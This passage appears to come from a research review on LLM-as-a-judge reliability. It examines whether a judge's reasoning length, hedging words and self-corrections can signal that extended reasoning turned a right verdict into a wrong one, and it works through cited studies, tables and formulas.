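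Reasoning effort barely changes how well Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judges. Its kappa in the scoring study stayed between 0.788 and 0.794 at every setting. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had it grade 200 proofs at its default setting and again with about four times as much reasoning. It agreed with the correct pass-or-fail grade on 84% of the proofs both times. Ten decisions changed, so five must have become correct and five incorrect. Random variation between two runs at the same setting could produce the same result. In the same study, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rose from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting, although on a different sample of proofs.

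*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested the widest range of recent judges, with ten models including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models graded 600 answers to very hard questions and were given the correct answers. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low made no difference.

That test had little chance of finding one. The researchers combined the ten models, three prompts and two effort levels into 60 judges, and used the judges' own verdict as the correct label wherever at least 90% of them agreed. All 60 agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, so every judge counted as right on those answers at either effort level. The study also did not test judges without reasoning. It did find that the choice of model strongly affects the kind of error a judge makes. The share of errors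 that consisted of accepting a wrong answer differed by up to 56 percentage points between models.

Outside judging, more effort also occasionally lowers accuracy in recent models. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what words such as "this" or "here" refer to while checking and revising a draft. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest effort (1 is perfect), but Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse at maximum effort than at high, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse at high than at low. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found diminishing returns on question-answering and coding benchmarks in every model family with several effort levels, and some declines in performance.

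The missing comparison may be impossible to make for some of these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a minimal setting but no way to turn reasoning off, and Claude Opus 4.7 sets its own amount of reasoning and does not accept a manual limit. Wani and colleagues warn that even when a company sells versions with and without reasoning, the two may differ in other ways. In these cases, an outside researcher can measure how well a judge performs, but not how many of its verdicts the reasoning corrected or made worse.

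## Reasoning length as a sign of a degraded verdict

A judge's family, size and initial confidence are all available before it reasons. Afterward, a developer can also examine the reasoning trace, and the simplest thing to measure is its length. Long traces end in wrong answers more often than short ones, so a developer could treat an unusually long trace as a warning sign and go back to the judge's fast verdict. This safeguard works only if long traces indicate that reasoning has made the verdict worse, but they may instead indicate errors that the judge would also have made without reasoning.

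### What a warning sign has to distinguish

Going back to the fast verdict fixes a degraded verdict but makes a corrected one wrong again, and it changes nothing when the two verdicts agree. As an example, suppose a hypothetical detector flags 70% of the degraded verdicts and 30% of the corrected ones from the Qwen3 judge whose RewardBench results appear in the first section.

In the Chat category, reasoning degraded 1.82% of verdicts and corrected 2.66%. If a detector flagged 70% of the degraded verdicts and 30% of the corrected ones, returning to the no-reasoning verdict on flagged items would fix 0.7 × 1.82 = 1.27% of all verdicts and spoil 0.3 × 2.66 = 0.80%, a gain of 0.48 percentage points. In the Reasoning category, where reasoning degraded 1.72% of verdicts and corrected 16.58%, the same detector would fix 0.7 × 1.72 = 1.20% and spoil 0.3 × 16.58 = 4.97%, a loss of 3.77 points.

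| Category | Degraded | Corrected | Corrected verdicts per degraded one | Effect of going back on flagged items, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.82% | 2.66% | 1.5 | +0.48 |
| Safety | 2.70% | 6.15% | 2.3 | +0.05 |
| Chat Hard | 3.96% | 22.53% | 5.7 | −3.99 |
| Reasoning | 1.72% | 16.58% | 9.6 | −3.77 |

In general, let D and C be the shares of all items with degraded and corrected verdicts, and let t and f be the shares of each that the detector flags. Going back changes accuracy by tD − fC, which is a gain when

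t / f > C / D

The hypothetical detector flags degraded verdicts at 2.3 times the rate of corrected ones, which is enough in Chat and just enough in Safety. In Reasoning, it would have to flag them at nearly ten times the rate. The more a judge gains from reasoning, the better the detector has to be. Where reasoning lowers accuracy overall, a developer could keep every fast verdict, so using a detector must also produce better results than that.

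A detector can predict errors fairly well and still fail this test. Suppose another detector flags 10% of the Chat Hard items on which both verdicts are right and 60% of all the others. It would catch 60% of the wrong reasoned verdicts and falsely flag only 24% of the right ones. But it would flag degraded and corrected verdicts at the same rate, and corrected verdicts are more common, so switching to the verdict given without reasoning on flagged items would lower accuracy by about 11 points.

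Trace length could easily behave like this second detector. Items that get two correct verdicts are mostly easy, and a judge may need few words for them. When reasoning changes the verdict, for better or worse, the item is probably harder and the trace longer.

### Hard items and long traces

Difficult items make a model write more and make it more likely to be wrong, so long traces and errors will occur together even if the extra length does no harm. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, an experimenter has to compare several traces on the same item, which can give the opposite result from a comparison between items. In the following invented example, a judge writes 100 traces on an easy item and 100 on a hard one.

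| Item | Right verdicts after short traces | Right verdicts after long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Hard | 3 of 10 (30%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Both together | 84 of 100 (84%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Long traces did better on each item, but they look much worse overall because 90% of them come from the hard item. A developer who replaced them with short traces would lower the judge's accuracy.

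Real data contain similar reversals. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, analysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones. Across puzzles, longer times went with lower success rates, because people solved the easy puzzles faster and more often. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so successful and failed attempts took almost the same time overall.

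Length can also distort other measurements. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tracked how a model's internal state moves while it writes. The path looked less direct on harder problems, but longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons. After the researchers adjusted for length, harder problems had the more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. This result concerns difficulty rather than correctness, but it shows that length can reverse the sign of a correlation.

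### Repeated attempts at one question

Wang, Zhu and colleagues provided early evidence from comparing responses to the same question in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, first published in April 2025. They collected 100 responses to each question from reasoning models and 256 from ordinary ones, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. They discarded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they calculated the difference in average length between right and wrong responses, then averaged these differences.

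In the reasoning models, which were mostly small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, correct responses were shorter than incorrect ones. In ordinary models, length had no stable relationship with accuracy. When the researchers sorted each question's responses into five groups by length, shorter responses were clearly more accurate on the hardest of the five levels of mathematics problems.

*ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two models trained on R1's outputs. On the same problem, wrong responses averaged 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7-billion-parameter model.

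These comparisons control for question difficulty, but they do not show that the extra length caused the errors. A model that makes an early mistake may reach a contradiction and keep reasoning to try to resolve it. In that case, the mistake lengthened the trace, and stopping sooner would not have corrected the answer. Neither study recorded the model's answers to the same questions without reasoning, so the model might have got some of the questions it failed after long reasoning wrong anyway.

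*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (June 2026) covers six open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On the visual puzzles, traces for wrong answers were about 2.2 times as long as traces for right ones. Among answers to the same puzzle, they were only about 26% longer, so most of the raw gap evidently came from differences between puzzles.

Wrong traces were again longer, by about 39% on the same item, on a set of short stories that test physical and social intuition. The third task most resembles a judge's choice between two answers, because it required a yes-or-no verdict about a set of relations. When Wang (2026) analysed the models alone, right traces were about 36% longer than wrong ones, but the wrong traces were longer in a joint analysis with human attempts at the same items. Neither result is reliable, because each model made only five to eight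 errors on this task.

The data contain only one trace per model for each item, so "the same item" here means different models attempting the same puzzle. This comparison only partly controls for difficulty, because a puzzle may be unusually hard for one model, which writes a long trace and fails, but easy for another, which succeeds quickly. The models also failed most of the visual puzzles. QwQ-32B, for example, failed 380 out of 400.

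Wang suggests an explanation in terms of when it is worth continuing. Let V be the expected value of answering now with the best available answer, and κ the cost of one more step. Continuing is worthwhile when

expected increase in V from the next step > κ

People often give up when they see little prospect of progress, so many human failures are short. A model's failures will be long if it keeps rating the next step as promising, or if its training rewarded long outputs for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Long searches could still raise overall accuracy if enough of them succeed, so a shorter limit could make the model less accurate even if most long traces are wrong.

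### The same model at different effort levels

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (February 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and effort setting on three mathematics competitions and a set of science questions. They collected 25 responses per question, sorted them into five equal groups by length and correlated length with each group's average accuracy. The correlation averaged −0.59 across the 32 pairings of a model-effort combination with a question set.

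That correlation was computed from the averages of five groups. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so even a correlation near −1 is weak evidence that a particular long response is wrong. The groups also appear to mix responses to different questions, in which case most of the long responses would come from hard questions.

The results for gpt-oss-120b are still informative, because they come from one model at three effort settings.

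| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +0.50 | −0.37 | −0.96 |
| AIME 2024 | −0.17 | −0.68 | −0.76 |
| HMMT 2025 | +0.87 | −0.79 | −0.97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +0.68 | −0.34 | −0.97 |

For gpt-oss-120b, longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks at low effort but less accurate on all four at high effort. Perhaps the model often stops reasoning too early at low effort, whereas at high effort it usually reasons enough and continues only when something has gone wrong. A developer who chose a length threshold at high effort and kept it at low effort would probably flag some of the model's better answers. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, length and accuracy were negatively correlated at every effort setting.

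Another experiment in the paper does compare responses to the same question. Chen and colleagues collected 48 responses to each question and took separate majority votes among all 48, the shortest half, the longest half, and the half with the highest "deep-thinking ratio". This ratio is the share of tokens for which the model's prediction keeps changing until roughly the last 15% of its layers. The figures below are averages over the four benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

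| Responses in the vote | gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| Shortest 24 | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| Longest 24 | 80.0% | 72.9% |
| 24 with the highest deep-thinking ratio | 85.7% | 79.9% |

The shortest responses beat the longest by 1.5 points in one model and 5 points in the other, so length carries some information about responses to the same question. However, compared with keeping every response, discarding the long half lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by more than three points and barely changed Qwen3-4B's.

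The deep-thinking ratio did slightly better than the full vote, with about half the computation. Chen and colleagues calculated it from only the first 50 tokens of each response, and on AIME 2025 this worked as well as using the whole response. A signal present in the first 50 tokens cannot come from errors made thousands of tokens later. The ratio may therefore help to pick good attempts, but it does not detect when a model changes from a right answer to a wrong one. It also requires access to the model's internal layers, which companies that sell proprietary models do not provide.

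### How well length predicts errors

The most favourable evidence for length as a sign of error comes from Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*. They tested reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 on ten sets of questions, mostly about general knowledge, medicine and science. For the 32-billion-parameter model OpenThinker2, length predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73 (chance is 0.5), ranging from 0.62 to 0.81 across datasets. Length predicted errors about as well as the models' stated confidence, and adding the two together nearly always did better than either alone.

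Devic and colleagues also checked whether difficulty explains the result. They tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had graded by difficulty. Traces for correct answers grew longer with each level of difficulty, but within every level, length still predicted errors better than chance. The researchers conclude that length reflects more than a question's difficulty. This seems right, but two questions at the same level can still differ greatly in how hard they are for this particular model. Comparing several traces on the same question would have been a stricter test.

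The link between length and error might also be an artifact of training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides each response's reward signal by its length. This reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers, so a model could learn to write at greater length when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that removes the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.56 before training to 0.585 with standard GRPO and 0.59 with the variant, so the division cannot be the whole cause.

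In that experiment, wrong answers to trivia questions after standard GRPO averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795, but the medians were only 836 and 631. A small number of extremely long failures produced most of the gap in averages. A threshold that flags only extremely long traces might therefore be reasonable, but one based on ordinary differences in length would not be.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes the claim that length becomes informative only after a model has learned to reason at length. Althoubi compared eight open-weight models or modes, including Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. On open-ended mathematics problems, length predicted errors about equally well for reasoning models (average AUROC 0.87) and the others (0.88). The best result, 0.93, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training.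 Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. The AUROC for length was 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

Length also transferred worst of all the signals. Its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight cases when it was applied to four benchmarks other than the one used for fitting. According to *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different way to detect errors from a trace, length is inconsistent from one model to another.

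Other studies give similar reasons for caution. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the two distributions overlapped too much for length to show whether a given trace was right. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), longer traces tended to go with slightly better results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of texts with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. Only two models had a statistically significant correlation, and both correlations were below 0.2. Extracting many causal links thoroughly may take more writing, and so may checking a long answer against a list of criteria, as some judges have to do.

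### Applying the results to judges

All these measurements come from models that solve problems or extract information. There is much less evidence about the length of a judge's own trace. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) studies judges, but it varies whether they see the reasoning behind the answer they are judging, which is separate from their own trace. It concludes that seeing this reasoning can help a judge or persuade it to accept a wrong answer. The length of a judge's own trace may depend on how much the judge has to read, so two long answers will probably produce a longer trace than two short ones, even if the choice between them is obvious.

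The translation study by Zhan and colleagues is more relevant. For very good and very bad translations, agreement with the human experts was associated with longer traces, the opposite of the usual pattern among problem solvers. But the study compared different translations, so differences between them could also explain this result, and it does not relate trace length to whether a fast verdict would have been right.

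There is also a mathematical reason to expect less from length in judging. A judge that chooses between two answers can be right by luck, and no signal computed from its output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives a limit for multiple-choice questions. Let a be the model's accuracy and g the accuracy of pure guessing. If the model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest, then

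K = (a − g) / (1 − g)

and the highest possible AUROC is

K / a + ½ × (1 − K) × g / a

The first term is the share of right answers that the model knew. The rest were lucky guesses, and even a perfect signal ranks those above the wrong answers only half the time. For a pairwise judge, g is 0.5. The Qwen3 judge was right on 78.8% of the Chat Hard pairs after reasoning, so K is 0.58 and the limit is about 0.87. Length would presumably fall well short of that limit, as it did on the multiple-choice questions. The formula assumes that the judge guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the answer, so it doesn't cover a judge that a persuasive wrong answer systematically misleads.

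### An experiment on repeated traces

Testing whether reasoning length is a sign of a degraded verdict would require a judge whose reasoning can be turned on and off, and a set of items with reliable labels. The judge would first give about a dozen verdicts on each item without reasoning, in both answer orders, to establish which answer it normally picks. It would then write perhaps 20 separate reasoning traces on the same item, using the same settings.

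Degraded and corrected verdicts never occur together on the same item, because the judge's usual fast verdict is either right or wrong. The experimenter therefore has to check separately whether traces that overturn the fast verdict are longer than traces that keep it, first on items where the fast verdict is right, and then on items where it is wrong and overturning it corrects the error.

| What length reflects | Fast verdict right | Fast verdict wrong |
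|---|---|---|
| Errors | Degrading traces are longer | Correcting traces are shorter |
| Any change of verdict | Degrading traces are longer | Correcting traces are longer |
| Only the difficulty of the item | No difference | No difference |

Only the pattern in the top row would support going back to the fast verdict after a long trace. If the pattern in the middle row holds, a study limited to items whose fast verdicts were correct would make length look like an excellent warning sign. A developer who relied on that result would discard the cases where reasoning corrected a wrong verdict along with those where it introduced an error.

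The experiment would have to be large, because at the rate in RewardBench's Chat category, 200 degraded verdicts would take about 11,000 reasoned ones. Many items would also contribute nothing, because all their traces would reach the same verdict. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B with thinking gave two or more wrong answers in eight attempts on only 25 of 500 mathematics problems. An experimenter could look for unstable items in preliminary runs, as long as those runs stay out of the final comparison.

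Even a clear result would not show that length causes the damage. To test this, Wang (2026) proposes randomly assigning token limits to repeated attempts by the same model at the same item, then measuring the probability of a right answer at each limit. If accuracy falls as the limit rises on items where the judge's fast verdict was right, longer reasoning is harmful. If accuracy stays level while the traces grow, the extra reasoning is merely verbose.

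To be a useful warning sign, reasoning length would also have to improve on a simpler method, majority voting. What counts as a long trace depends on the item, so a developer would need several traces to know the usual length, and could take a majority vote over those same traces. Althoubi tried giving more weight to answers with better signals, including shorter length, but this was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. The weighted and plain votes differed in only about 1.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56% of those.

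## Hedging and self-correction as signs of a degraded verdict

Reasoning traces of the same length can differ in how often the judge hedges with words like "maybe" or reverses its conclusion. A developer might therefore look for wording that shows when reasoning has made a verdict worse. This would be especially useful with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

### Three kinds of marker

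Hedging expresses uncertainty about a claim, with words such as "might", "possibly" and "perhaps". Self-correction marks a change of direction, usually with "wait", "actually" or "hmm". Checking phrases, such as "let me verify", introduce a test of something the model has already written.

An invented example contains all three. A judge has to decide which of two answers gives the right number of days from 20 February to 10 March 2024, and it writes:

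> Answer A gives 18 days, which might be right. Wait, 2024 was a leap year. Let me verify. Nine days to 29 February plus ten more makes 19. Answer A possibly forgot the leap day, so Answer B is better.

These 40 words contain two hedges, one self-correction and one check. The hedging density is 2 / 40, or 5 hedges per 100 words.

Density matters because long traces contain more of every kind of word. A 1,000-word trace with 10 hedges and a 4,000-word trace with 40 have the same density, but a detector that counts hedges would flag the longer one just because of its length. Density can still vary with length. If a model opens every trace with a confident summary of the question, the summary takes up a larger share of a short trace and lowers its hedging density, even when the model is just as unsure in the rest of the text. An experimenter therefore has to compare traces of similar length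 or include length as a separate variable in a regression.

A detector that looks for traces with no hedges depends even more on length. If a model hedges at random once every 500 words on average, a 200-word trace has a 67% chance of containing no hedges, while a 2,000-word trace has less than a 2% chance.

The words counted as hedges also need to be chosen carefully. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, counted hedges such as "seems", "could" and "unclear" in models' moral verdicts, ignoring any that came within three words after "not" or "never". They also considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", but such words can state a firm verdict, as in "Your reaction is reasonable", and none of the 200 uses they read expressed uncertainty.

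### Explanations of classroom talk

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of an explanation predicts errors in a task close to judging. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro read transcripts of school mathematics lessons and labelled what the teacher was doing in each utterance, such as repeating a student's answer or pressing for reasons. Like judges, the models applied written definitions to someone else's text. The researchers judged the models' labels correct or incorrect by comparing them with labels that trained mathematics educators had already given the same utterances.

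The models wrote a short explanation with each label, and the researchers collected 30,300 of them. They converted each explanation into a list of word weights, with higher weights for words that are frequent in that explanation and rare in the others. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, to predict from these weights whether the label was right.

The detector's predictions were 81.1% accurate, with an F1 score of 0.83, on 6,110 explanations not used in its training. The published precision (0.807) and recall (0.854) imply that the larger class made up about 54% of these explanations, so always predicting that class would have been about 54% accurate. The paper is inconsistent about whether the recall is for right or wrong labels. The detector caught 85% of the wrong labels if the recall is for wrong labels, and 76% if it is for right ones.

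Explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and more words about thinking, such as "think" and "realize". They were also longer for most types of label. Explanations of right labels contained more causal words, such as "because", at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12 in explanations of wrong labels. Contrasting words such as "but" and "however" were about equally common in both.

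The causal words are too rare to be much use in a single case. If explanations are about 20 words long, a rate of 0.18 per 100 words means about one causal word in every 28 explanations. The detector used the whole vocabulary, and many of the most informative words describe the lesson and have nothing to do with hedging. When a model labelled an utterance as restating, "verbatim" and "repeats" suggested that the label was right, while "clarify" and "rephrase" suggested that it was wrong. Restating means repeating a student's words, so an explanation that says the teacher rephrased them contains evidence against its own label.

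Even the paper's main example of hedging is doubtful. In it, Gemini described a teacher rephrasing a student's question about a floating object to make clear that the measurement "might not be the whole volume". Here "might" is part of the lesson's content and expresses no doubt about the label. Gemini's explanation also contains "because", which is supposed to indicate a right label. Words about thinking have a similar problem, since teachers often ask students about their thinking. A judge's trace is likely to contain many such false hedges, because judges quote and paraphrase the answers they compare.

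The 81.1% accuracy may also be somewhat too high. All four models labelled the same utterances, and Ahtisham and colleagues do not report keeping the explanations of one utterance together when they split the data. The detector may therefore have recognised some utterances from its training set. The explanations are justifications that the models wrote alongside their labels, not traces of the reasoning that led to the labels. The study has no fast labels for comparison, so it can't show whether writing an explanation ever turned a right label into a wrong one.

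### The ratio of hedging to checking

*SELFDOUBT* treats doubt as less worrying if the model then resolves it. Its score compares how often a model hedges with how often it checks its work, using word lists made for each model.

To start the lists, the researchers asked several language models, five times each, for words that express uncertainty and words that express checking. They kept the words that appeared in most runs of most models. An embedding model converted each word into numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers averaged these numbers to find the centre of each group, removed the words furthest from it, and repeated the process for up to six rounds. The ten words closest to the centre became the starting list for each group.

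Next, the researchers adapted the lists to each model using 90 of its traces. They took every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine traces and calculated

Δ = similarity to the checking words − similarity to the hedging words

The researchers put phrases with a Δ above a threshold on the checking list and phrases with a Δ far enough below zero on the hedging list, and they discarded those in between. This procedure doesn't require knowing which answers were right, although the researchers did set the thresholds separately for each model.

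If a trace contains h hedges and v checks, its hedge-to-verify ratio is

h / (v + 1)

Adding 1 avoids division by zero when a trace contains no checks. The invented trace about the leap year has a ratio of 2 / (1 + 1) = 1, and without "let me verify" the ratio would be 2. The ratio removes some of the effect of length, because both counts grow as a trace gets longer, but it doesn't remove all of it. A trace ten times as long with the same mix of markers would have a ratio of 20 / (10 + 1), or about 1.8.

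The full score also uses the model's stated confidence. The researchers express each measure in standard deviations above or below its average, reverse the sign of the ratio so that higher means more reliable, and add the two. For example, a trace with a ratio one standard deviation above average and stated confidence half a standard deviation above average scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The researchers tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science, logic and general knowledge. The table gives each measure's average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, groups repeated answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. The other two measures based on ten responses also estimate how much the responses differ in meaning.

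| Measure | Responses needed per question | All models | Models with full traces | Models with summarised traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT score | 1 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence alone | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
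| Trace length alone | 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Semantic volume | 10 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Geometric uncertainty | 10 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The SELFDOUBT score beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and question set, with about a tenth of the computation. It also beat a combination of trace length and stated confidence, but the difference was statistically significant only for the four models with full traces, not overall. Counting markers therefore adds only a little predictive value beyond trace length.

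About a quarter of the traces contained no hedging, and 96.1% of these ended in the right answer. The researchers checked the 54 wrong answers by hand and attributed only eight to model error. They put the rest down to faulty answer keys, mismatched formats or ambiguous questions, which raised the accuracy to 99.4%. However, they looked for grading mistakes only among the answers marked wrong, so the correction could only raise the accuracy, and the original 96.1% is the safer figure.

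Overall accuracy was about 80.5%, so traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time. Hedging is therefore only weak evidence of a wrong answer, although its absence is a good sign. As with trace length, part of the difference in accuracy probably comes from easy questions, which are likely to produce both unhedged traces and right answers.

A degraded verdict is always wrong, so if the 96.1% figure held for a judge, reasoning could have degraded at most 3.9% of its verdicts with unhedged traces. But in the RewardBench results of Jayarao and colleagues, reasoning degraded only 1.7% to 4% of all verdicts in each category. A developer would therefore learn very little about whether reasoning had degraded a verdict from knowing that its trace contained no hedges.

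### Markers in traces of similar length

Wang, whose comparison of humans and reasoning models appears in the previous section, separated wording from length more carefully. Wang counted "wait", "actually", "hmm", "let me reconsider" and similar markers per 1,000 characters of each trace, then used a regression to estimate how this density differed between right and wrong answers, adjusting for trace length, model and item. Wang calls these markers hedges, but most of them signal a change of direction, so they count as self-correction here.

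On the visual puzzles, traces that ended in wrong answers had 0.43 more of these markers per 1,000 characters than traces of similar length that ended in right ones. This difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0007). On the yes-or-no questions about relations, which are closer to a judge's choice between two answers, the estimated difference was larger, at 0.82, but could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The models made too few errors on those questions to show whether the markers are linked to wrong answers there.

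Stronger phrases, such as "scratch that" and "ignore that", did not differ significantly in frequency between correct and wrong traces on either task. The clearest sign of error on the yes-or-no questions was repetition. The rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in the wrong traces. Repetition did not predict errors on the visual puzzles, so a detector tuned on one task could miss the errors on another.

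These results, like Wang's on length, compare different models on the same item, so they cannot show whether a given model writes "wait" more often when it fails than when it succeeds.

### Self-correction after the answer has settled

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) looks for the point at which a model settles on its final answer, and compares markers such as "wait" before and after it. A reader would naturally take "wait" to mean that the model is about to reconsider its answer.

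Each trace was cut after every sentence, and the model was forced to answer at each cut. Let p(i) be the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, p(i) − p(i − 1). In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer at a single sentence.

Much of the trace came after that sentence. Depending on the questions, Google's Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43–68%. The text that followed had little influence on the answer. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer to competition mathematics problems 95% of the time. When they cut the trace at the boundary and altered a fifth of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer 61% of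 the time.

The researchers then counted the sentences that had "wait", "but", "check", "let's" or a similar marker among their first three words. These sentences were about as common after the boundary as before it, and no marker shifted consistently in one direction across the three models. A developer therefore cannot tell from the word "wait" alone whether the model's answer is already settled. To find out, the developer would have to force an answer after each sentence or examine the model's internal activity.

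Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where the model was wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This removed every case in which reasoning could have degraded a right answer. The remaining traces were essentially all corrected answers, and the study found plenty of self-correction in them. A developer who returned to the verdict given without reasoning whenever a trace contained "wait" would probably throw away many corrections. The study can't show whether such words are even more common when reasoning makes an answer worse.

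### Hedged traces with an early verdict

Hedging can also make a model seem open-minded when it took a side early. To study this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 9,831 reasoning traces from three models on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked whether each trace favoured a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before considering both sides. Gemini's labels matched those of human annotators on 87% of a small sample.

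By this measure, 58.3% of the traces reached a verdict early. A simple search for verdict words puts the first sign of a verdict later, on average 54% of the way through the text, because many traces begin by summarising the story. When the researchers excluded the summary, the search also found early verdicts in about 58% of the traces.

The researchers also had Gemini look for checking, which they defined broadly enough to include arguing for the other side. They counted a check as strong if it could plausibly have changed the verdict.

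| Model | Early verdict | Any checking | Strong checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.2% | 85.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 85.5% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.4% | 86.0% | 14.0% |

QwQ-32B hedged the most, with 3.91 hedges per 100 words. It was also the most likely to take a side early and the least likely to make strong checks. All three models checked about equally often, so a detector that counts checks would have missed the large difference in the quality of those checks. This is a problem for the hedge-to-verify ratio, which counts a perfunctory "let me double-check" the same as a real test.

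The researchers argue that long traces can be misleading in the same way. Their averages do not support this as a comparison between models, because QwQ-32B wrote the shortest traces, at 353 words compared with 638 for Claude. The figures for checking also need caution, because the paper gives the share of traces with checking as 45.8% in the main text and 85.6% in the appendix without explaining the difference.

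### Corrected and degraded verdicts can read alike

The wording of a trace or explanation contains some information about whether the final answer is right. But none of these five studies compares fast and reasoned verdicts on the same item and then relates the change to the wording, so none shows that hedging or self-correction can detect when reasoning has turned a right verdict wrong. As with length, a useful signal would also have to distinguish these degraded verdicts from ones that reasoning has corrected.

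There is a good reason to doubt that counting markers can do this. In the invented trace, the judge first leaned towards Answer A, then correctly switched to Answer B. With one factual mistake, it could have written this instead:

> Answer B gives 19 days, which might be right. Wait, February only has 28 days. Let me verify. Eight days to 28 February plus ten more makes 18. Answer B possibly added a leap day, so Answer A is better.

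If the judge's fast verdicts matched its first impressions, reasoning corrected the verdict in the first trace and degraded it in the second. But both traces have 40 words, with two hedges, one self-correction and one check in the same order. They differ only in whether the judge accounted for 2024 being a leap year, which a list of markers can't detect.

A judge can also reason its way from a right verdict to a wrong one without sounding unsure. Zhao, Hooi and Ng found that gpt-oss-20b often invented details to support a wrong answer when it reasoned for longer. If the model stated those details confidently, a hedging detector would miss the error and might treat the trace as especially reliable.

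The position of a marker may be more informative than the number of markers. An experimenter could take items where repeated runs have established the judge's usual fast verdict, then force a verdict immediately before and after each "wait". This would show which self-corrections change the verdict and in which direction. The experimenter could then test whether the wording around harmful changes differs from the wording around helpful ones. If it doesn't, adding more words to the list of markers won't help detect degraded verdicts.

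### Word lists for different judges

A threshold that suits one judge may not suit another. In the *SELFDOUBT* experiment, 30.2% of gpt-oss-20b's traces contained no hedges, compared with 4.3% for the smaller of the two Qwen3 models. Ahtisham and colleagues' detector had an F1 score above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 but about 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A developer who switches to a new judge would have to rebuild the word list and choose the threshold again.

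The lists in *SELFDOUBT* also come from models answering exam questions. They transferred from one question set to another, but a judge may also use the listed words to describe the answer it is judging. It may write that an answer "checks its result" or "may be too long", and neither phrase shows how the judge reached its verdict. If a judge quotes a medical answer that correctly warns of possible side effects, the answer's hedges will appear in the judge's trace. At a minimum, a developer should remove quotations before counting matches. It would also help to read a sample of the matches, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did with words such as "reasonable".

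### Hidden and summarised traces

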